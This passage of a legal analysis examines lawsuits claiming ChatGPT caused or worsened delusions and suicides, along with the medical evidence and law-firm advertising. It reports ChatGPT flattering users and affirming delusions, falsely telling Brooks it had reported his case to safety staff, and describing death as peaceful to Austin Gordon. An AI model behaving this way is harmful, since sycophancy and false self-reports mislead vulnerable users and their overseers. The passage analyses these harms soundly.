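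His lawyers connect this to two changes OpenAI made in April, the sycophantic update and an expanded memory that let ChatGPT draw on what it had recorded about a user. In its notes on Irwin, ChatGPT mentioned a "severe emotional low" and "multiple major breakthroughs". It told him that his theory was among the most robust of its kind and had survived testing from every angle. When he wrote that a talk with his mother had steadied him, ChatGPT replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12.

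On 26 May, after three days of apparent mania, Irwin's mother took him to an emergency department. He entered psychiatric care at the Mayo Clinic voluntarily but left within a day. He then became a danger to himself and his mother, and doctors committed him to another hospital from 28 May to 12 June. On 18 June a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". He returned to hospital for five days at the end of June and for a month from 25 July. He also lost his job and his home. His lawyers count 63 days in hospital, though the dates they give add up to 57 at most.

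The note is valuable because his psychiatrist wrote it while treating him, months before the suit. A jury would still have to examine each link between the design and the illness, and some are weaker than others.

The hurried launch of GPT-4o does not explain Irwin's case well, because OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and he used ChatGPT for almost a year afterwards without trouble. The sycophantic update is a better explanation, but OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April 2025, about three weeks before the worst exchanges. His lawyers say that the withdrawal did not undo the trust he had already built up. They could also use the May 2025 transcripts to argue that GPT-4o remained dangerously flattering after the company had supposedly fixed it. The expanded memory was operating throughout this period.

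Irwin hadn't slept for days by 19 May, and sleep loss can bring on mania. But mania also makes people sleep less and talk more, so the 1,460 messages may have been a symptom of his illness as well as part of its cause. Experts for both sides will want to know whether the chatbot's flattery came before the first signs of mania. They have a better chance of finding out than in most psychiatric disputes, because the logs record when he sent each message.

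The relapses are harder for the plaintiff. His lawyers say Irwin stayed away from ChatGPT for about two months before late July. If so, he wasn't using it when he fell ill again on 28 June. Psychosis can outlast whatever set it off, so this doesn't rule out ChatGPT as the cause. But brief psychotic disorder by definition lasts less than a month, and OpenAI's experts may argue that the relapses point to a different illness, which might have appeared without ChatGPT. His lawyers also say he returned to ChatGPT on 26 July, a day after he had gone back into hospital, and they will have to explain how.

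Irwin's lawyers attached a document in which ChatGPT accepts responsibility for his crisis, and they present it as an admission of "multiple critical failures". It has little value as evidence, because a model that flatters its users is likely to produce a confession when asked for one, and it has no special information about why Irwin fell ill. Brooks's lawyers allege that ChatGPT falsely told him it had reported his case to OpenAI's safety staff, which illustrates how unreliable such statements are. The same two firms represent both men, and would have trouble asking a jury to believe one statement and not the other.

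Irwin wants damages, a refund of his subscription and a court order against OpenAI. The order would require clear warnings about dependency, quarterly audits by an independent monitor, and the deletion of models built from conversations that OpenAI had obtained without proper safeguards. Deleting a model could cost the company far more than compensating one man, and a judge would probably hesitate to order it. OpenAI would also have to notify a user's emergency contact when the user expressed delusional beliefs, which would require the company to judge which beliefs were delusional.

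### "AI-related delusional disorder"

The lawyers prefer "AI delusional disorder" to "AI psychosis", which they call a non-clinical term. They may have taken the phrase from a September 2025 WIRED article, which Tech Justice Law Project recommends on the web page with their complaints, *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases*. In the article, James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, said that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better name because the reported patients mostly had delusions, without the other symptoms of psychosis.

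In Irwin's complaint, the lawyers describe people who become preoccupied with talking to a chatbot and often lose sleep, appetite and weight. They say the condition can appear after a few days or several months of use, and that longer uninterrupted use seems to raise the risk. They acknowledge that the condition's scope and prevalence need more research.

Psychiatrists recognise delusional disorder, so adding "AI-related" could help in court by making the condition sound like an established subtype, which it isn't. The phrase also fits some of the clients poorly. Delusional disorder is ordinarily diagnosed when the delusion itself is the main symptom, but Irwin's doctors recorded mania, and he talked to people who weren't there. The petition also applies the phrase to Lacey and Enneking, though the firms' accounts of them describe depression and suicidal thoughts and mention no delusions.

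The lawyers explain the condition through "aberrant salience". In this theory of psychosis, disturbed dopamine signalling makes trivial things feel important, and the person forms delusions to explain the feeling. A chatbot that calls every idea a breakthrough might plausibly add to that feeling. But the studies the lawyers cite for the theory concern schizophrenia and people at risk of psychosis, not chatbot users. One source they cite for the claim that chatbots trigger psychosis-like experiences is a 2024 review of trials testing whether chatbots relieve depression and anxiety. The lawyers will need better sources before a judge reviews their experts' opinions.

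### What the medical evidence shows

Psychiatrists were discussing the danger before these cases. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. An August 2025 paper on TJLP's reading list proposes that a chatbot can help sustain mania through emotional contagion. The chatbot matches the tone of an elated user's messages, and its replies lift the user's mood further. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, that people who receive constant flattery come to feel they need no one else's opinion and spend less time with those who might give them a more realistic view.

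The first evidence that this harm actually happens came from individual patients. In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never been psychotic before, and the doctors could read her chat logs. But she had depression and anxiety, took stimulants for attention deficit disorder and had gone without sleep. She later relapsed after stopping her antipsychotic medication. With so many possible causes, the doctors could not tell how much the chatbot had contributed.

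Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London collected 17 reported cases the same year. They found delusions but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of schizophrenia, which supports MacCabe's point about the name. Such a collection can show what these episodes have in common but not how often they occur, because people report dramatic cases and not uneventful conversations.

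In a study published in 2026, Østergaard's group searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number may be higher, since clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, so it supports the idea that chatbots worsen mental illness more than the idea that they cause it.

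Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight chatbot models in 16 simulated conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user became steadily more delusional. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. Some did much better than others, which helps plaintiffs who must show that a safer design was feasible. But no real person took part, so the test can't show that such replies make anyone ill.

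Experiments with real people have measured milder effects. In a study of 1,604 participants released in October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who consulted a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more. Irwin's lawyers quote this result but attribute it to "OpenAI's own research", although the researchers were mostly at Stanford University. This matters because a company's own findings would be evidence of what it knew. The study also appeared after Irwin had left hospital.

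OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week trial of 981 people, published in March 2025. Those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation but let them choose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The trial did not test for delusions.

None of these studies compares how often heavy chatbot users and similar people who don't use chatbots become psychotic. Epidemiologists used roughly this kind of comparison to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. The evidence makes it plausible that a flattering chatbot can strengthen a delusion. There is much less evidence that one can make a healthy person psychotic.

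### Caused, worsened or failed to interrupt

Triggering an illness and worsening one lead to different results in court, though the lawyers often write "triggering or worsening" as if the two were interchangeable. If ChatGPT caused an illness that the person would not otherwise have had, OpenAI could owe damages for all of it. If ChatGPT made an existing illness worse, the company would owe damages only for the added harm, though that can still be the whole loss if the added harm was the person's death.

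A company is harder to hold liable if its chatbot only failed to interrupt an illness, because the law rarely makes anyone responsible for not rescuing a stranger. But manufacturers do have to guard against dangers their own products create, so the lawyers compare ChatGPT's missing safeguards to a missing blade guard on a saw. The comparison works only if ChatGPT contributed to the danger.

Brooks has the best argument that ChatGPT caused his illness. His lawyers say he had no sign of mental illness before May 2025. He then spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, convinced that he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it told him the discovery was real. He recovered after describing the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

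His lawyers can present Gemini's answer as proof that a chatbot can dispel a delusion in one reply. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemini was responding to a fresh summary while ChatGPT was continuing weeks of conversation. A new ChatGPT session with its memory off might have given the same answer, but that would strengthen Brooks's complaint about memory and long conversations.

Shamblin's case is closer to one of ChatGPT worsening an illness than causing it. His parents allege that changes to ChatGPT caused "immediate harm" to his mental health, and according to McGuireWoods's summary, they claim that it caused his illness as well as his death. But he had told them in 2023 that he had considered suicide in high school, and a doctor prescribed him antidepressants in December 2024. His parents say that such drugs don't work against the kind of harm ChatGPT was causing, but they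 cite no evidence.

They also have to show when ChatGPT changed. In January 2024, when Shamblin mentioned overthinking, ChatGPT encouraged him to see a therapist, and his parents contrast this with its later behaviour. But it was already writing to him in casual lower case, four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Some of its later familiarity may have come from imitating his style, which was full of slang and nicknames. That could still be a defect, but it would be harder to blame on one model.

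Shamblin wrote in July 2025 that he had been using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m., and his parents refer to "AI products like, and including, ChatGPT". OpenAI will want to know which other products he used. But as in Bergman's asbestos cases, ChatGPT needs only to have been a substantial factor in the harm. The parents have the transcript of a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted more than four hours and ended shortly before he died. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him throughout. If the transcript supports this, his earlier use of AI apps will matter less.

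Ceccanti's history is difficult for both sides. He stopped using ChatGPT at his wife's request and had a psychiatric breakdown, which the lawyers attribute to withdrawal. He improved, resumed using it and gave up therapy. He stopped again with a friend's help, and died after a brief evaluation at a behavioural health centre. OpenAI can say that the crises came after he had stopped, and may blame the centre for releasing him within hours. His wife can answer that quitting can be dangerous for someone who is dependent, as it is with alcohol. Researchers have not yet established that people can become physically dependent on a chatbot.

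Enneking and Lacey were already struggling when they confided in ChatGPT, so their families will probably argue, too, that it made their condition worse. If OpenAI objects that it had no duty to rescue Enneking, his mother can answer that people who lead someone to expect help can become liable if that person relies on it. She alleges that ChatGPT led her son to expect help when it told him what would bring a human response.

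### OpenAI's response and its estimates

OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and told Steakin it was reviewing the filings. A spokesperson said the company trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support. In October 2025, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's latest free model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. It said the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

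The company set those standards and measured the results itself, but the figure still implies that it could make large improvements within months. The seven plaintiffs will ask why it had not done so before they were hurt. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the company's support agents had already told Brooks, after several emails, that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

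On 27 October, ten days before the suits, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Irwin's lawyers cite both figures, but wrongly say that the smaller one also includes users with acute suicidal thoughts.

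The numbers are alarming, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, more than 2.5 million of them would have it even if the chatbot had no effect on their health. OpenAI's estimate is far below that, partly because many people with the illness have no symptoms in a given week or don't reveal them in a chat.

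The plaintiffs can use the estimates to show that OpenAI can detect these users. The estimates don't by themselves show what the company knew in the spring and summer of 2025, because it published them after all seven people had come to harm. Weekly rates from before and after the April 2025 changes would be more useful, broken down by how heavily people used ChatGPT and whether its memory was on. A rise among heavy users soon after the changes would be better evidence of causation than anything in the complaints. OpenAI may be able to calculate these rates from its records, and the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask for them in discovery.

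## DeCruise v. OpenAI and the "AI injury attorneys"

In January 2026 Darian DeCruise, a student at Morehouse College in Georgia, sued OpenAI in San Diego. Like Irwin, Madden and Brooks, he had survived and said ChatGPT had drawn him into delusions. His lawyers, The Schenk Law Firm, advertised themselves as "AI injury attorneys", and Mashable used the phrase in its headline about the case.

### Darian DeCruise's suit

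DeCruise alleges that GPT-4o convinced him he was a prophet. According to *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage in the OECD's database of AI incidents, he became psychotic, was hospitalised and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. He says ChatGPT's design made him emotionally dependent on it and that it never recommended medical help. The Recorder, a California legal newspaper, counted his suit as one of 11 against OpenAI.

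His lawyer Benjamin Schenk told Ars Technica that OpenAI had "engineered GPT-4o to simulate emotional intimacy, foster psychological dependency" and blur the difference between a person and a machine. By saying "engineered", Schenk blames OpenAI's design decisions rather than anything the chatbot said about God. He also implies that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent, which could support punitive damages if proven.

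DeCruise doesn't have to prove any such intention to win on a design defect, and it would be hard to prove. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI describes misjudging its training signals and not testing for the result. Internal documents may contradict that account. But if his lawyers promise a jury a deliberate scheme and can show only carelessness, they risk making a good negligence case look like a failure.

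DeCruise's diagnosis of bipolar disorder is a bigger difficulty. Irwin's psychiatrist diagnosed a brief disorder and named chatbots as the likely cause, but bipolar disorder usually lasts for life. It runs strongly in families and often first appears in the late teens or early twenties, when many people are at college. Someone in a manic episode can also believe he has a divine mission without ever having used a chatbot. OpenAI can therefore argue that DeCruise would have fallen ill anyway.

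His lawyers can answer that ChatGPT brought the episode on earlier or made it worse. But the damages might then cover little more than a hospital stay and its aftermath, rather than decades of treatment.

The allegation that ChatGPT never recommended medical help is much easier to test, since the logs record whether it did. If it didn't, OpenAI can't respond to DeCruise as it did to the Raines, by pointing to the times the chatbot urged their son to seek help.

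The case began in San Diego, where the Schenk firm is based, though neither DeCruise nor OpenAI is. It didn't stay there long. The San Francisco Superior Court received notice of it on 26 January, heard the petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases four days later, and included DeCruise's suit in its order of 3 February. The judge also paused all the included cases until a coordination judge took over. The Schenk firm, with a single filed case, had soon joined a proceeding where other lawyers had already done much of the shared work.

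### The Schenk Law Firm

Frederick Schenk, his sister Lynn and his son Benjamin opened the firm in February 2025. Frederick had spent about 40 years at another San Diego firm and, like Bergman, had handled many asbestos cases. In 2023 Judge Kuhl appointed him to the committee of plaintiffs' lawyers steering the social media cases in Los Angeles. Lynn had served in Congress and later as chief of staff to California governor Gray Davis. Benjamin had worked as a trial lawyer and founded a company that invests in commercial property.

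*Siblings After Decades of Legal Success Join Forces* (Times of San Diego, 2025) lists the new firm's fields as personal injury, civil rights, business, environmental and mass tort law. The article doesn't mention AI, and the closest topic is Frederick's work on social media addiction. The firm therefore probably adopted the "AI injury" label later that year or early in 2026, around the time it filed its first suit against OpenAI.

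In February 2026 the firm merged with Lizerbram Law, also of San Diego. David Lizerbram had run a business transactions practice for more than 20 years and had been of counsel to the Schenk firm, a looser affiliation than partnership, for about a year. According to Daily Journal's *Schenk law firm merges with Lizerbram Law* (2026), he became a partner to lead its work for businesses. But the firm also began using his blog to look for people harmed by chatbots.

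The longest of these posts is Lizerbram Law's *AI-Induced Psychosis*. It defines the condition as a psychotic episode that a chatbot triggers, maintains or significantly worsens, and concedes that this is not a formal diagnosis "yet". Its warning signs include lost sleep, secrecy about the app and feeling chosen for a mission. The post then discusses the law, comparing a chatbot without safeguards to a chainsaw without a guard, and ends by offering a free consultation.

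Parts of the post are overstated. It states that "Software is a product," although OpenAI disputes this for ChatGPT and Kuhl's 2023 ruling on social media suggests otherwise. A family reading the post could easily think that one of the main questions in DeCruise's case was already settled.

Lizerbram Law's post says that The Schenk Law Firm has represented people since 1979 and recovered more than $25 billion for its clients. The firm opened in 2025, so the date presumably refers to Frederick's career; he finished law school in 1978. The post doesn't break down the $25 billion, but it may come from tobacco litigation. Frederick advised Davis in a case against tobacco companies in the 1990s, and forecasters expected California's share of the 1998 national tobacco settlement to reach about $25 billion over 25 years. If so, the money went to the state and local governments, and someone in DeCruise's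 position can learn very little from the figure about what the firm might win for him.

The blog is more careful about causation. Lizerbram Law's *What Causes “AI Psychosis”?* acknowledges that technology alone rarely causes a mental health crisis and attributes these crises to a combination of user vulnerability and manipulative design. This claim is easier to defend than the one implied by the word "induced", and it may be enough to meet the "substantial factor" test in court.

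By October 2026 the firm had also taken a case about medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence. The label "AI injury" is broad enough to cover both kinds of client, unlike "AI psychosis".

### How firms look for clients

Many larger and older firms are looking for the same people. Most of their web pages offer a free case review and a contingency fee, and explain the alleged danger in words a worried relative might type into a search engine. Lizerbram Law's *Symptoms of AI Psychosis* opens by saying that more people are searching for those symptoms.

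The Social Media Victims Law Center avoided the term "AI psychosis" in its complaints but uses "AI chatbot psychosis" on its website for families. Search habits probably also explain this inconsistency, since few people search for "delusional disorder". AWKO Law's *AI-Induced Psychosis* is unusually explicit about the purpose of such names, with a section headed "Why 'AI-Induced Psychosis' Works as a Legal Construct".

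The firms differ more in which clients they seek. Gibbs Mura's *AI Chatbot Lawsuits* explains how to begin an "AI Injury Lawsuit" over chatbots such as Character.AI, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie AI, for harms ranging from suicide to the sexual exploitation of minors. Lieff Cabraser's *AI Chatbot Dangers* invites anyone who has suffered significant financial losses or physical or emotional harm through a chatbot. RDCY's *AI Chatbot Injury and Wrongful Death Lawyers* focuses on serious harm connected with GPT-4o. It also warns families not to assume that a tragedy makes an AI company legally responsible, which few advertisements do.

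Edelson PC markets itself as the first firm to bring these cases. In *Artificial Intelligence*, it says "We didn't piggyback on existing litigation" and claims to have brought the first case over AI-facilitated stalking. This is partly a criticism of competitors who started advertising after the early suits made the news. But a firm that starts later may still serve a client well, and may be able to use evidence that the first firms paid for.

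Wisner Baum publishes one of the broadest lists of criteria. Qualifying use of a chatbot may include talking about depression or anxiety, or asking for advice on personal decisions. Qualifying harms include worsening depression and compulsive dependency, even if the person never went to hospital. The firm encourages people who aren't sure whether they qualify to get in touch anyway.

That could include many people. In the petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's order, the lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025. About one American adult in 12 has a major depressive episode in a given year. As a rough estimate, if ChatGPT's users were typical of American adults, more than 5 million of them would have an episode in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on mood, and some would have talked to it about how they felt.

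No firm could represent that many clients or would want to. A broad list brings in calls, and the firm chooses among the callers. It could lose a large fee by missing a strong death case, and turning away a weak caller takes only a few minutes. As in other mass torts, firms have less incentive to choose carefully once a coordinated proceeding exists.

### From a web form to a court filing

Filling in a form doesn't make somebody a client. Intake staff, who often aren't lawyers, usually call back to ask which chatbot the person used, when and how heavily, what happened, and what doctors said about it. They should also ask about earlier illness, other possible causes and other law firms, because the answers may rule out a case. The date of the injury also matters, because California generally gives people two years to sue over a personal injury, with some exceptions. A person hurt in the spring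 of 2025 could lose the right to sue in the spring of 2027.

If the case looks promising, the person signs a contingency agreement and lets the firm request medical records. The firm then needs the conversations. Lizerbram Law calls a full export of the account the "gold standard" and asks for a timeline of when chatbot use rose and when behaviour changed. An export is better evidence than screenshots because a family may capture only the most shocking replies and leave out the warnings that came before them. Morgan & Morgan's *ChatGPT Wrongful Death Lawsuits* tells parents not to delete the account, clear browser data, reset devices or alter saved conversations before speaking to a lawyer.

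Lizerbram Law urges families to stop chatbot use at once, by deleting the app if necessary, and later in the same post tells them not to delete the account. Families can do both, because deleting the ChatGPT app from a phone leaves the conversations on OpenAI's servers. But a frightened parent may not notice the difference, and OpenAI's policy is to erase deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

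The lawyers then have to compare the logs with the medical history. In a case like DeCruise's, they would want to know whether the talk of prophecy began with the user or the model, and whether he was already sleeping badly or behaving strangely by then. If he was, the firm may still have a claim that ChatGPT worsened his illness, but it should expect a smaller award and a longer argument between experts.

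Some firms refer the clients they find to other firms. TruLaw's *AI Suicide Lawsuit* offers a free evaluation and says the firm's team connects families with experienced attorneys. A referral can help the family if the second firm has more money or trial experience, and the first firm often takes part of the fee. California allows this split if the lawyers agree in writing, the client consents in writing after a full explanation, and the total fee doesn't increase because of it.

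Other people find a lawyer through a news or claims website. Waite (2026), on the site Top Class Actions, invites readers to complete a form and names two firms, one in Florida and one in Arizona, as responsible for the page. She warns about unreliable answers on medicine, law, money or personal wellbeing, so someone who lost savings after taking a chatbot's advice might respond as readily as a bereaved parent. Readers would do well to check who will receive the form before describing a psychiatric illness in it. Lawyers must generally protect a prospective client's confidences even if they decline the case, but a website operator does not automatically have the same duty.

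### What lawyers may advertise

For most of the twentieth century, professional rules stopped American lawyers from advertising. The Supreme Court struck down such bans in Bates v. State Bar of Arizona (1977), holding that the First Amendment protects truthful advertisements for legal services. Lawyers recruiting plaintiffs for chatbot suits rely on that protection, and the companies being sued also rely on the First Amendment.

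A second decision, Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel, is closer to the chatbot advertisements. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, placed newspaper advertisements seeking clients among women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious pelvic infections. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio couldn't punish him for offering accurate information and advice to people with a particular legal problem. But it upheld his reprimand for promising that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, because he hadn't mentioned that they might still owe costs.

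Some current advertisements could be misunderstood in the same way. Wisner Baum promises clients who lose that "you owe us nothing", which appears to cover both fees and costs. Lizerbram Law promises only that they will pay no legal fees. California's advertising statute requires lawyers who offer contingency fees to say whether a losing client will owe costs, but they needn't mention costs if the client won't owe any. Whether Lizerbram Law's promise is adequate therefore depends on its agreement with the client.

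California also prohibits false or misleading statements about a lawyer or the lawyer's services. Even a true statement can break this rule if it gives people unjustified expectations. For example, a large figure for past recoveries might do so if most of the money came from a very different kind of case.

Misstatements about the law can mislead clients too. In the May 2025 ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies, Judge Conway left the free speech question open and accepted the app as a product for only some of the claims' purposes. TruLaw tells readers that the ruling rejected the free speech defence and established that chatbots are products. Wisner Baum says that courts "have already recognized" psychological harm from chatbots as a compensable injury. Elsewhere, the firm says only that courts are allowing the claims to proceed, which is much safer. I doubt regulators would pursue a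 firm over a generous reading of one ruling, but it could mislead a family weighing a settlement offer.

Under a separate California rule, a lawyer may not claim to be a certified specialist without certification from the State Bar or a body it accredits, and no such certificate exists for AI injury. Lawyers may still say that they concentrate or specialise in a field if that is true, so *About Frederick Schenk*, a profile on a lawyer directory, can describe his "specialization" in asbestos, social media addiction and underage gambling. "AI injury attorneys" is a weaker claim because it only describes the work, and readers can't tell from it how many such cases a firm has filed or tried.

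The rules are strictest about approaching people directly. Lawyers generally may not phone or visit a stranger to offer their services for money, because a grieving person may find it hard to refuse. A web page avoids this problem because the reader makes the first contact, but in these cases the reader may be delusional or may have recently lost a child.

### Weak claims and ready-made diagnoses

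Critics of mass tort advertising argue that it fills the courts with people who have no real claim. The 20,000 dismissed earplug claims are one example. The silica dust litigation is more troubling because the people who recruited the plaintiffs also supplied their diagnoses.

In 2005 Janis Jack, a federal judge in Texas, examined about 10,000 claims for silicosis, a lung disease that comes from breathing silica. Law firms had found many of the plaintiffs through companies that screened workers with mobile X-ray machines, and 12 doctors had diagnosed more than 9,000 people. Thousands of the plaintiffs had already claimed for asbestosis, although few people have both diseases. Jack concluded that the diagnoses had been "manufactured for money".

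Nobody has shown anything similar in the chatbot suits. But a guide to the symptoms of "AI psychosis" could influence a claim less directly. Someone recovering from mania might read it, recognise a few signs and describe the whole illness in those terms to a doctor, who might then write them down. Lizerbram Law tells families that medical notes mentioning AI, or delusions about technology, are "vital" to a case. That is true, but families also learn from it which words would be useful. Irwin's diagnosis is less open to this suspicion because it predates his suit.

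Chat logs give OpenAI some protection that the silica defendants didn't have. They record what the user and the model wrote before any lawyer was involved, and OpenAI can check them against its own copies, so a client can't invent 1,460 messages. But a genuine log proves only that the conversations took place. A borrowed diagnosis could still be used to link them to the illness, which is already the weakest part of these cases.

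Legal advertising can also affect people's health. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission warned seven law firms and client-finding companies that their television advertisements about prescription drugs might be unlawful. Some viewers had stopped taking their medicine after seeing such advertisements, and suffered strokes or other serious harm. The nearest equivalent in chatbot cases is the advice to stop using the chatbot immediately. That may well be sensible for most people in the middle of a delusion, and Lizerbram Law also urges families to seek a psychiatric evaluation and emergency help. But the lawyers for Joe Ceccanti's widow attribute his first breakdown to withdrawal from ChatGPT. If they are right, families should have a clinician's help when they take a chatbot away.

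### People who never make a claim

One argument for advertising is that it reaches injured people who would otherwise do nothing. Zauderer's notices brought him more than 200 enquiries, and he filed suits for 106 of the women who replied. Many women with a Dalkon Shield had no easy way to connect an infection with a device that a doctor had fitted years earlier. An advertisement could tell them about both the connection and their legal rights.

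Research on medical negligence suggests that such silence is normal. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined about 30,000 hospital records from New York in 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Critics of lawyers can cite the same study, because it found no injury caused by negligence in most of the claims it matched to hospital records.

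Chatbot harm is easy to miss in the same way. Sewell Setzer's therapist didn't know about Character.AI, and the Raines found their son's conversations only after he died. A person who still believes that ChatGPT has revealed his destiny won't think he has been injured. When Megan Garcia wanted to sue in 2024, the lawyer she called had to look up what a chatbot was, but a family in the same position now would find a dozen firms in a few minutes.

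The label "AI injury attorneys" helps with that search and probably does little harm. The broad lists of qualifying harms are more worrying, because they encourage people with ordinary depression to blame a chatbot that may have had nothing to do with it. Firms can limit the damage by reading the full chat logs and earlier medical records before they file. Judges can force them to do so by requiring each plaintiff to produce both soon after joining a coordinated proceeding. This would cost far less than a deposition, and DeCruise's lawyers should have no trouble complying if his conversations match his complaint.

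## How the count of cases reached eleven

Press reports around 20 February 2026 called DeCruise's suit the eleventh of its kind against OpenAI, but that number was already out of date. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court had listed twelve cases in his coordination order of 3 February, and at least one more was pending in federal court.

### The suits in order

The table covers suits filed against OpenAI before the end of February 2026 over psychiatric illness, suicide or a killing by a delusional user. It may be incomplete, because courts don't keep a separate list of chatbot cases.

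| | Filed | Case | Court | Lawyers | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 August 2025 | Raine | San Francisco | Edelson PC, TJLP | Suicide |
| 2 | 6 November 2025 | Shamblin | Los Angeles | SMVLC, TJLP, Lanier | Suicide |
| 3 | 6 November 2025 | Fox, for Joe Ceccanti | Los Angeles | SMVLC, TJLP | Delusions, suicide |
| 4 | 6 November 2025 | Madden | Los Angeles | SMVLC, TJLP | Delusions |
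| 5 | 6 November 2025 | Brooks | Los Angeles | SMVLC, TJLP | Delusions |
| 6 | 6 November 2025 | Lacey | San Francisco | SMVLC, TJLP | Suicide |
| 7 | 6 November 2025 | Enneking | San Francisco | SMVLC, TJLP | Suicide |
| 8 | 6 November 2025 | Irwin | San Francisco | SMVLC, TJLP | Delusions, mania |
| 9 | 11 December 2025 | First County Bank, for Suzanne Adams | San Francisco | Edelson PC | Killing by a delusional user |
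| 10 | 29 December 2025 | Lyons, for Stein-Erik Soelberg | Federal, Northern California | Hagens Berman | Delusions, suicide |
| 11 | 12 January 2026 | Gray, for Austin Gordon | Los Angeles | Paul Kiesel | Suicide |
| 12 | January 2026 | DeCruise | San Diego | The Schenk Law Firm | Delusions |
| 13 | January 2026 | Jacquez | Alameda | Not identified | Delusions, self-injury |

Fortune (2025) reported First County Bank's suit on 11 December, and the table uses that date. The order of the last two cases is uncertain. The San Francisco court received notice of DeCruise's suit on 26 January and of Jacquez's on 29 January, but lawyers don't always give notice promptly, and notice of Gray's suit took two weeks.

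### Soelberg's estate

Emily Lyons sued as the representative of Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate 18 days after his mother's estate did. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the two estates named the same defendants. In Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, her lawyers allege that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's mental health crisis and failed to guide him towards professional help. The other suicide cases make much the same claim, so her suit belongs in the table. Murphy could not have included it in his order because it is a federal case.

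OpenAI tried to stop the federal suit while the mother's case went ahead in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, and federal judges may give way to a state case on this basis only in exceptional circumstances. Daily Journal (2026) explains that the state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg killing his mother, and the federal case on whether it contributed to his suicide. Two juries could therefore reach different conclusions from the same conversations.

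A researcher could easily miss one of these suits or mistake them for a single case. Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges* refers to "the Soelberg lawsuit" without making clear which estate filed it. Law360's docket entry *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) lists the case type as "Other Statutory Actions", so a search of federal dockets limited to product liability or personal injury would miss it.

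### Stephanie Gray's suit

Stephanie Gray sued on 12 January over the suicide of her son, Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026), he had used ChatGPT without apparent trouble until OpenAI released GPT-4o, when he began to treat it as a confidant. He was also seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist. He disliked GPT-5 and was relieved when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025. In October he began a conversation that runs to 289 pages, in which ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline once. ChatGPT allegedly described death as peaceful and rewrote his favourite childhood book as a farewell to the world.

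Gordon died about two months after the Raines sued, so OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody had told it of the danger. But on 28 August Gordon himself asked ChatGPT about Adam Raine's death and worried that its messages to Adam resembled its messages to him. OpenAI may say that a man who had read about the case and kept using ChatGPT would have ignored a printed warning. Gray's lawyers can answer that ChatGPT undermined the warning he got. It first dismissed the story as rumour, then accepted it and assured him that their relationship was different.

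Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports that Gray accuses OpenAI of manslaughter and of encouraging suicide, as Shamblin's parents do. She also wants a court to make ChatGPT end any conversation about suicide automatically and alert the user's emergency contact. The demand to end conversations would reopen the dispute in the Raine case over whether it is safe to stop talking to a suicidal person. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* quotes a statement OpenAI gave the network, which called the death "a very tragic situation" and said the company had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

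### John Jacquez's suit

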